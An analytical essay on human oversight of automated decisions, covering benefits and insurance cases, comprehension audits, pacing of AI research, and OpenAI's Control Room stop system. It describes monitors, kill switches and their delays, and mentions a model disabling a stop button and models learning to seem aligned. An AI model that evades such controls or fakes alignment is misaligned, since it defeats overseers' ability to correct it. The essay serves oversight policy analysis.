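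Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a more serious accusation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they ask people to do things that research suggests they mostly can't, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that these policies make matters worse by legitimizing faulty systems. An agency that could never defend letting a system decide by itself can adopt it if an official makes the final decision. If the official can't correct the errors, the system does the same harm as it would alone, but the agency and the vendor can say that a person was in charge.

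Green proposes to replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if it was approved. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, so the benefits office would have to test whether people with eight seconds per file catch wrongful refusals, presumably before any honest claimant was wrongly refused.

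Defenders of individual review can reply that Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after the Act's separate requirements for accuracy and risk management have been applied, and does not expect oversight to make up for a bad system. Institutions also work with averages. An institution can establish that a system wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants, but someone still has to open a particular claimant's file to find out whether that person was wrongly flagged.

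Banks (2026) offers a different defence in *Humans-around-the-loop*. Banks agrees that human oversight is unreliable but thinks lawmakers have concentrated too much on one person and one machine. On this view, reviewers learn to judge a system's output through contact with colleagues, developers and the people affected. That contact can weaken when the output seems so certain that professionals stop asking each other for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. The remedy would be to protect these relationships, including the disagreements. This seems sensible, and it would have suited the statistics tutors, who never found out whether their comments mattered. But the essay doesn't test whether reviewers with better relationships catch more errors.

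Green's proposal and individual review are compatible, since an institution can decide whether a system may run while reviewers deal with particular cases. They conflict when an agency has no evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Green would not let the agency use the system, while a defender of individual review might accept imperfect reviewers because only a person could put some cases right. For decisions as serious as accusing someone of fraud, Green's burden of proof seems reasonable, because testing reviewers on planted errors takes little effort compared with reversing tens of thousands of findings.

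Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their arrangements for human oversight. They do not have to show that the arrangements work or get the public's approval for them.

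## Who answers for what the system is set to achieve?

A public body has usually decided what it wants the system to do by the time it describes its oversight arrangements under Article 27. Reviewers rarely have a say in that decision, although it can do more harm than all the mistakes they fail to catch.

### Aims, measures and single outputs

A refused benefit claim results from at least three decisions. Someone chose an aim, such as reducing fraud without harming honest claimants. Someone turned that aim into a measure or instruction the system could follow, such as "flag claims with unexplained payments", and a reviewer approved that particular refusal.

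Suppose the director of the benefits office instead wants to cut spending by a tenth. An analyst notices that unsigned claims are easy to refuse and sets the system to flag them. The reviewer has an hour per file and never makes a mistake. Every form the system flags is indeed unsigned, so the reviewer approves every refusal, and people who qualify for help go without it because of a formality.

An office can also pursue a good aim with a bad measure. Michigan's unemployment agency presumably wanted to find real fraud, but its wage-averaging rule led to false findings even when investigators applied it correctly.

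A reviewer in either office could notice the problem and complain, and might deserve some blame for keeping quiet. But overturning one refusal doesn't change the aim or the measure, and someone who sees one file at a time may never notice the pattern. Reviewers have more influence if they can judge an instruction before the system acts on it. Claude Code users can do this, and they reject 39% of plans. They also chose the aim themselves, unlike an employee in a benefits office.

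### The insurer and the 1% target

nH Predict is a program that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 for over $1 billion. UnitedHealth used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people on Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older Americans.

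InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported on internal company documents. According to STAT, UnitedHealth managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

If that goal applied to each patient, someone predicted to stay 20 days could stay about five hours longer before the employee missed the target. If it applied to an employee's average, 50 such patients would have a predicted total of 1,000 days and could exceed it by ten days. One patient who needed two more weeks would exceed that allowance.

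In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that they allege the tool, nH Predict, overrode physicians' decisions. The company says it uses the tool only as a guide, and in court it has called the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise".

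Both sides could be partly right. Physicians may have made every decision to end coverage, while managers judged staff by how closely the stays matched the prediction. In that case, a human was in the loop every time, and the target still influenced the results.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. One would expect this increase if the tool was driving decisions, but the insurer may have changed other policies too, and the denial rate alone doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

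The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the insurance contract and the duty to carry it out in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the main question is whether they did. The court may never have to decide whether a 1% target was acceptable.

Even so, the March 2026 order covers much more than individual decisions. UnitedHealth has to hand over documents about the tool's development goals, whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgement, and how much the company expected to save on these claims by buying naviHealth. It also has to disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company had argued that the normal pursuit of profit can't show bad faith.

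The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the source code. This seems sensible, because the code would show how the program arrived at 20 days but not what happened to an employee who allowed 25, which a performance review could show.

According to UnitedHealth, thousands of employees took part in decisions to end coverage. Each of them may bear only a little responsibility, for a few cases. Probably far fewer managers set the target, but they influenced all of those cases.

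The plaintiffs' main theory of damages also concerns the arrangement as a whole. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for a review process they didn't get. This argument doesn't seem to require proof that each denial was medically wrong. UnitedHealth wants to reply with the "filed-rate" doctrine, under which, roughly, courts shouldn't second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

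On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed the company to add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members, or whether nH Predict had determined anyone's coverage.

### Does accountability require understanding?

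It seems fair that managers should answer for a target they set. It is less clear how much they need to understand about the thousands of decisions that follow from it. The programmer Armin Ronacher discusses a similar problem in software in *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026). His argument is roughly this:

1. Machines cannot be accountable for what they produce.
2. Somebody has to be.
3. People can be accountable for a machine's output only if they understand it.
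4. People can understand only a limited amount in a day.
5. So the accountable person limits the pace, however fast the machine works.

Ronacher concludes that he is now the bottleneck, and adds that he "was the bottleneck all along". He is unsure whether this will last.

The claim that machines can't be accountable holds up fairly well today. A model can produce an explanation on request, but it has no money to pay a fine, and nobody knows whether retraining it would count as a penalty. Ronacher limits the claim to "non-sentient machines", but sentience may be the wrong test. Courts routinely fine companies, which aren't sentient but have money and owners who don't want to lose it. Someone could give an AI agent a deposit to pay for its mistakes, but whoever provided the money would bear the loss.

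Ronacher thinks that somebody must be accountable because "society will demand it". That is a safe prediction about medical care, but a less certain one about a hobby project. *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a post on the software blog Three Dots, describes a feature that took 50,000 lines of AI-generated code and seemed to work. It would have been ready to release in a side project, but people depended on this product, and the risk of an outage was too great to release the code unread.

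The third premise, that accountability requires understanding, is the weakest, and Ronacher himself gives a counterexample. Before the industrial revolution, a weaver was responsible for a bad piece of cloth. Once factories took over, the factory as a whole became responsible and replaced the cloth without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong with it.

Managers are in a similar position. A newspaper editor answers for articles they didn't read before publication, and a hospital director answers for operations they didn't watch. To give a decent account of why an error got through, they need to know how the organisation trains people, what it rewards them for and how mistakes come to light. Without that knowledge, an editor can't explain much but may still have to resign.

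People can be accountable for outputs they don't understand, but they can't explain those outputs well, and it may not be fair to blame people for them. Three Dots takes a similar position on code. Its rule is "you ship it, you own it", yet its author often doesn't read generated code for the user interface, as long as the interface looks right and works.

The factory's solution works only when the customer can see the fault and the goods can be replaced, as with a hole in a piece of cloth. An insurer can't go back and provide the three weeks of rehabilitation a patient needed last spring, and the patient may not know they should have had it. Ronacher suspects that "single-use plastic software" will follow the same course as cloth, which seems plausible for software that can be discarded with little loss.

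The amount that people can understand in a day can also change. Three Dots recommends making agents write more readable code. If readers instead rely on another model's summary, they will get through more, but they have to trust the summary.

If all this is right, an accountable person has to slow work to reading speed only where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice or reverse. Ronacher describes how two open-source projects have responded to the large number of AI-written changes. OpenClaw had let more than 2,500 proposed changes pile up, while Pi automatically closes proposals unless they come from people it trusts. He also wonders whether we could "push accountability upwards", but says it isn't clear how. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit are attempting this by trying to make the company pay for how it arranged its reviews.

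### When AI does most of the research

This problem is severe at AI companies, because models now do much of the work of building the next models. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the 75% figure and said that engineers approve the code.

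Companies have begun to measure parts of research other than coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people and programs oversee it, and where computing power goes. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to Campbell's September report, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

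凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research that Claude leads. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to assess Claude's own role. The rating could be accurate, but an outside check would make it more convincing.

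METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides part of such a check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public with less evidence to judge by.

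OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. But when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention in over half of cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say people still choose the aims. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals.

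An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how the company divides this work. Its researchers gave Claude agents an open question, roughly whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves.

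People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents scored extremely well, but their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where the company would presumably want to use it. A reviewer who checked each experiment for errors might have approved them all without discovering this.

People may not always be the ones who choose the aims. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

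The companies differ on whether review limits their progress. *When AI builds itself* predicts that review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it already has. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and also mentions computing power. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (Selsam, 2026) lists other causes of delay, including ambiguous experimental results, decisions about what to scale up, and waiting for large experiments to finish.

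These accounts may all be right, because a company can be short of reviewers for its code while its research waits for computers. Review also delays only the work that has to wait for it. At Anthropic, automatic monitors checked over a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of those, without holding up the rest of the work.

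Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed code change. The company estimates that this would have prevented about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the automated review can catch some that people don't. Because the test included only bugs that people had missed, it doesn't show which bugs people catch that Claude would miss.

Besides speed, Selsam worries that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and he writes that he barely looks at raw code himself. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are personal impressions, but they come from people who do the work. Neither company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what they approve.

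Selsam also describes AI research as largely a game of improving a few carefully chosen measures. He fears that models will become better at seeming to share human aims, so that measures of alignment rise whether or not the models are safe. If so, people could keep the right to choose the aim but be unable to tell whether they had achieved it.

### Testing whether people understand what they approve

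Bodkin and colleagues propose that outside auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. In a *comprehension audit*, the auditors pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The contribution may include hundreds of code changes, most written by agents. The auditors study it first, then question the people who directed the work, giving them little notice so that they can't cram.

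The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last 90 minutes. Contributors explain what their work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they reached their results. They can use AI to find and display things, but not to analyse them or answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as at least one of them can answer on each important point. How much they have to know depends on the subject:

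- *Deep understanding*: the design, how the software behaves, and the process by which the team made its decisions.
- *Familiarity*: the main findings and the analysis of results.
- *Limited understanding*: the inner workings of the AI model. Contributors don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can.

The paper gives an invented example of how this could reveal something that ordinary review had missed. A team has built a program that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks about experiments that stop early, the leader says the program leaves them out of the ranking. The code actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished experiment could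 win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

In another invented case, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and can't properly justify discarding the first run. The team passes with recommendations, because the engineer understands what happened and can reason about the mistake. The audit tests knowledge and leaves others to deal with poor scientific judgement.

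After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it. After repeated failures, the unit would temporarily lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases. A team could also pass conditionally, with a deadline for filling smaller gaps, and could appeal. Individuals should not be disciplined for failing, so that staff do not become scapegoats. This proposal makes human understanding a condition for going ahead, whereas other proposals for slowing AI development rely on tests of what models can do, limits on computing power or waiting periods.

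Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share p of contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

It takes 17 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Suppose a company has 1,000 contributions and nobody properly understands a quarter of them. Seventeen audits would find about four of these 250 and leave about 246 in use. Management would know that it had a problem, but would still have to find most of the contributions that nobody understands.

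### Less comment on each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI to show that human attention is falling behind. They compared early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI, and the true share is probably higher because many tools leave no trace.

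The share of changes that another person reviewed stayed near 80% for changes without traces of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but that gap disappears when the analysis gives more weight to projects with more contributors. Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

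In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to about 1.8 on changes without traces of AI and 1.4 on changes with them.

People may still have made as much effort as before. Regular contributors' median output rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level. If comments per line fell to 0.4 times their earlier level, the total number of comments would be about 1.1 times what it was (2.8 × 0.4). This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups of changes. But the result resembles what happened at the software company that doubled its output, where reviewers' comments also didn't grow with the code.

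Comments are an imperfect sign of attention here too, and the line counts include files that no one would normally read. The data support the claim that reviewers are stretched, but they don't measure how well anyone understands the code, which is one reason for proposing audits.

### The cost, and explanation without control

One objection to comprehension audits is the time they take. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, plus the time to train the auditors and give them access. The company would spend about seven hours per audit, which a large AI company could easily spare. Qualified auditors may be harder to find, since they need to know as much as the researchers and be free to fail a company that may be paying them.

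Most of the burden of the audits would come from changing how people work. If agents do three days' work for every day of yours, and you might have to explain any of it next week, you have to read more or start fewer agents. A company that took the audits seriously would therefore give up some speed, which is hard to do when competitors don't. Bodkin and colleagues think rules binding all the companies would best protect against this competitive pressure.

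They also expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers check more carefully, though experiments on accountability have given mixed results. Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. If a trial found no failures, it would be hard to tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

Another objection is that people can explain a system without having real control over it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that researchers, unlike the operators who end up in a moral crumple zone, are supposed to control what they build. That is a reasonable answer where a team can change its own design, but it is less convincing if the team's managers have fixed the aim and the deadline. The audit checks whether people know enough, which is only one of the conditions for holding them responsible.

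A UnitedHealth employee might have passed an audit by explaining how nH Predict arrived at 20 days and what the 1% target required, even if the employee had no power to change either. It would be more useful to ask the managers who set the target what they wanted it to achieve, what they expected to happen to patients who recovered slowly, and how they would have found out if they were wrong.

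## Which roles can a reviewer usefully play?

An employee with no power over an insurer's targets could still help a patient, for example by explaining why the insurer has stopped paying and how to appeal. Catching errors is only one of the jobs an organisation can give a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person in the loop:

- *Correcting errors.* A program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. The physician knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and adjusts the estimate. Correction can also mean countering bias, such as facial recognition that makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men.
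- *Taking over in failure.* A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive.
- *Giving reasons.* A manager tells an employee why the company is dismissing them, so that the employee can accept the decision or contest it.
- *Protecting dignity.* A judge sentences an offender in person, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better.
- *Bearing accountability.* Software suggests a treatment but leaves the decision to a physician, who answers for it.
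- *Standing in as a symbol.* An agency adds an official to show that it has done something about the risks of automation.
- *Adding friction.* A website makes visitors pick out the pictures that contain a pipe, so that a fraudulent program can't complete a purchase by itself.
- *Preserving a job.* A trucking company keeps a driver in an automated truck because a union insists on it.
- *Linking system and user.* A tax adviser enters a client's details into a program and explains the jargon in the result.

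### What a person can do just by being there

Some roles only require a person to be present. The truck driver keeps the job by sitting in the cab, no matter how well they watch the road. Other examples are a symbolic official and a "liability sponge", who takes the legal blame for decisions they couldn't affect.

Preserving jobs can be a reasonable aim. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to their communities, and that wages keep the economy going. But in trucking, the driver gets most of the benefit, while everyone else on the road shares the risk if human drivers cause more accidents than automated trucks would.

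To protect a person's dignity, a human reviewer seems to need to do something for them, such as consider their circumstances or let them answer. Some people think a decision becomes more humane simply because a human takes part in it, but a claimant who learned that an official had spent eight seconds on their file would hardly feel respected.

Someone who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached its result, but doesn't need the power to change it. Without that understanding, they can only make up a plausible reason afterwards. This can still work as public relations. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI took part in it. A person's involvement could therefore make a decision look better even if the reasons were poor. (In the same study, where the data came from mattered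 far more than who or what made the decision.)

The tax adviser needs time with the client and a working knowledge of the program, but little authority. Correcting errors and bearing accountability fairly both require all three. The table below lists what each role that involves real work requires and suggests a measure of success for it.

| Role | When the person acts | What they must see | Power they need | Is delay a cost? | Measure of success |
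|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Before the output takes effect, or while they can still undo it | The case, including evidence against the output | To change the result | Yes | Errors removed minus errors added, weighted by seriousness |
| Taking over in failure | When the system breaks down or meets something it can't handle | The system's present state and any warnings | To stop the system or do the task by hand | Yes, often a dangerous one | Time to reach a safe state in surprise drills |
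| Giving reasons | When the affected person learns of the decision | How the system reached the result | To get information from whoever runs the system | Yes, usually a small one | Whether the reasons are true and useful in an appeal |
| Protecting dignity | Before the decision is final | The affected person's own account | To act on what they hear | Partly, but listening takes time | Whether people got a hearing that could have changed the result |
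| Bearing accountability | Before approval, and later when someone asks for an explanation | What the system does and its known risks | To refuse or postpone approval | Yes | Whether they can explain the decision and had real control over it |
| Adding friction | Before a step that is very fast or hard to reverse | That the step is about to happen | To hold it back | No, it is the purpose | Harm prevented, compared with the cost of waiting |
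| Linking system and user | While someone is using the system | What the user wants and what the output means | To enter and correct information | Yes | Whether users get the right result and understand it |

No single measure would suit every role. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That measure works for the physician and the pilot, but a manager who gave honest reasons for every dismissal and never reversed one might score zero. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act asked for human oversight to reduce risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", which Crootof and colleagues interpret as partly about correcting errors and partly about protecting dignity.

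Gaube and colleagues also distinguish roles by how demanding they are. The least demanding is a handover, where a person takes over from a failing system. Detecting errors is harder, and the hardest is "synergy", where people and the AI together do better than either alone. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment detected some errors but did not achieve synergy.

### When delay is the purpose

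In high-frequency trading, computer programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks by requiring a person to approve each trade.

A reviewer who catches no errors can still prevent harm by slowing the system down. Suppose a faulty program makes 1,000 trades a second and loses $2 on each. If someone takes a minute to notice, it loses $120,000. If a person has to approve each trade and takes ten seconds over it, only six trades go through in that minute and the loss is $12, even if the person approves all of them without thinking.

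The pause works because the harm comes from speed. One bad trade does little damage, but thousands can go through before anyone reacts. Other programs might also sell because the price is falling. A pause gives people time to find out whether there is any reason for the fall.

Such a rule would remove most of the advantage of high-speed trading, and Crootof and colleagues mention this as another possible aim. A regulator who wanted only the delay could require a timer. A human reviewer is worth the salary if they might do something a timer can't, such as ask why the program is selling.

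Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow down AI research for a similar reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines a possible law that includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve future ones. It also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

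A fixed wait causes a proportionally longer delay as research gets faster. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. A wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, would add at most 42% to that time, and probably less, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. If AI reduced the 180 days to 30, the same wait could add up to 250%. Even if the work took no time at all, a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit the company to between four and six new models a year. This is the kind of limit Amdahl's law describes, though Amodei intends it.

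Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow about 26 models a year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier" and covers research aimed at making later models more capable. A company could perhaps avoid such a rule by making a series of small upgrades, none of which counts as an advance. As reported, the rule seems to let Anthropic use the new model for safety research immediately.

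### Waiting for a date or for a result

The 14 days end whether or not anyone has found a problem. Amodei's outline for a law has separate requirements for risk assessment, for testing and auditing, and for evaluators who work inside the company, so any examination would happen under those.

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model instead has to pass one review before the company's own staff can use it and another before the public can. During research, the company keeps the model in an isolated environment. At the staff stage, it monitors the model closely and tests its alignment, and for public release it adds protection against misuse.

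OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for an even earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, these documents would amount to a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because new capabilities make it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

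A review can end in refusal. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This suggests that the review wasn't a pure formality, but one refusal doesn't show how many unsafe models the process would catch, and OpenAI was judging its own product. A company in a hurry could also get through a review in an afternoon, which a 60-day wait would prevent. The two would work better together, with a minimum period for the review and no promise that the model will pass.

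If a model has a hidden flaw and nobody looks for it during a 75-day wait, users will still meet the flaw when the wait ends. A pause in trading can help even if nobody examines anything, because slower trading is itself safer. Amodei's wait could help in a similar way, by keeping research from accelerating beyond anyone's ability to follow it, but it wouldn't find a flaw in a particular model.

Amodei seems to agree that the time has to be used well. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that slower progress would let risk prevention keep up, and that companies "must make wise use of the time we gain". Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal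 systems. The public doesn't know how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed anyway, so the number is hard to interpret. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, so this delay is more like a review than the 14-day wait is.

A company that waits may lose ground to rivals that don't, though. Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose over 80% of it by pausing for 75 days while its rival carried on, and about 15% by pausing for 14 days. The Straits Times links Anthropic's choice of the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei describes that wait as a first step, says the company may lengthen it, and says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its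 successor.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that they may find it hard to agree. A law could make all American companies wait equally, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

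Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But he criticizes Anthropic's broader strategy of setting an example for other companies to copy. A company that races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices also encourages them to race. If that is right, Anthropic's example can't replace a rule that applies to everyone. The worry about rivals is a stronger reason to want such a rule than to oppose waiting.

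### The power to stop a system

A wait applies before a model starts on something. Once it is running, someone may need to stop it, and how much harm it does until then depends on three delays:

harm before the stop = harm per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

OpenAI has built a central system called Control Room to shorten the last of these. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026), an article on a French technology site, says the company had reason to change its procedures after an alert did not lead to the expected stop.

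凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of a model during training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

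If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is working again. This design is sensible because a person or a model that disabled the stop button to keep a job going would stop the job instead. Control Room already covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

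The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, staff must pause any activity that the monitors flag unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the activity continues in the meantime and staff use the full 30 minutes, eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the total time by only about 2%, so faster decisions would help far more.

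OpenAI's 30-minute rule does set the right default. The activity has to stop unless a person can justify continuing, so a distracted or uncertain reviewer causes a delay instead of letting something dangerous run. At level 6 on the older scale of automation, the computer goes ahead unless a person objects in time.

OpenAI responds to some events without waiting for a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training takes place without an internet connection and that the job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop seems right where the signal is clear and a false alarm wastes only some computer time. People are more useful for judging ambiguous alerts and deciding when it is safe to start again.

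The power to stop an agent also can't replace approval in advance. An agent could delete the branches of a software project in less than 35 seconds, and stopping its output would not bring them back. A program that the agent had already started on another computer might keep running. The power to stop is most useful when harm builds up over minutes or hours.

Stopping a training run is fairly easy because the computers can sit idle while people work out what happened. A pilot can't pause a plane in the air and has to keep flying it. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover requires the person to know what is happening when they take over, which can be hard if the system has been in charge.

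Two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and show what can happen when pilots have the authority to take over from an automatic system but lack information about it. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, an automatic flight-control system. Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about MCAS, so the pilots' training materials contained too little about it. The company had also considered and rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots to the system's presence.

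Organisations can test a reviewer's power to stop a job more easily than they can test most other kinds of review. They can send a false alert without warning, then measure whether the job stops and how long each step takes. Such a drill might have revealed OpenAI's problem before a real alert did. Staying ready to stop a job requires monitoring, which adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

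### When one person has conflicting roles

Authority to stop a system means little if using it damages the reviewer's career. Suppose an engineer can halt a training run, but their manager judges them on whether it finishes on time. The engineer has a strong reason to decide that an ambiguous alert is a false alarm. It would be better to give the decision to someone who isn't judged on meeting the deadline.

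A reviewer can't slow decisions down either if the organisation judges them on speed. An official who handles a file every eight seconds and stops for ten minutes to telephone a claimant will fall 75 files behind. The office may tell its staff to take care over difficult cases, but those who do will score worse against its targets.

A reviewer can't fairly serve as both a symbol and the person held accountable. An agency may keep an official mainly to reassure the public, then name that official as responsible when something goes wrong. This is unfair unless the official had enough time, information and authority to deserve the blame, and an official who has all three is more than a symbol.

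The role of protecting jobs is sometimes presented as the role of catching errors. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch the system's errors. They cite the American Medical Association, which prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The physicians may well be right that they catch errors, but the argument can obscure another solution, which is to require a more accurate system. The argument also gets weaker as AI improves, since people tend to lower the accuracy of a system that is better than they are at the task. Someone who values the job for other reasons would do better to give those reasons openly.

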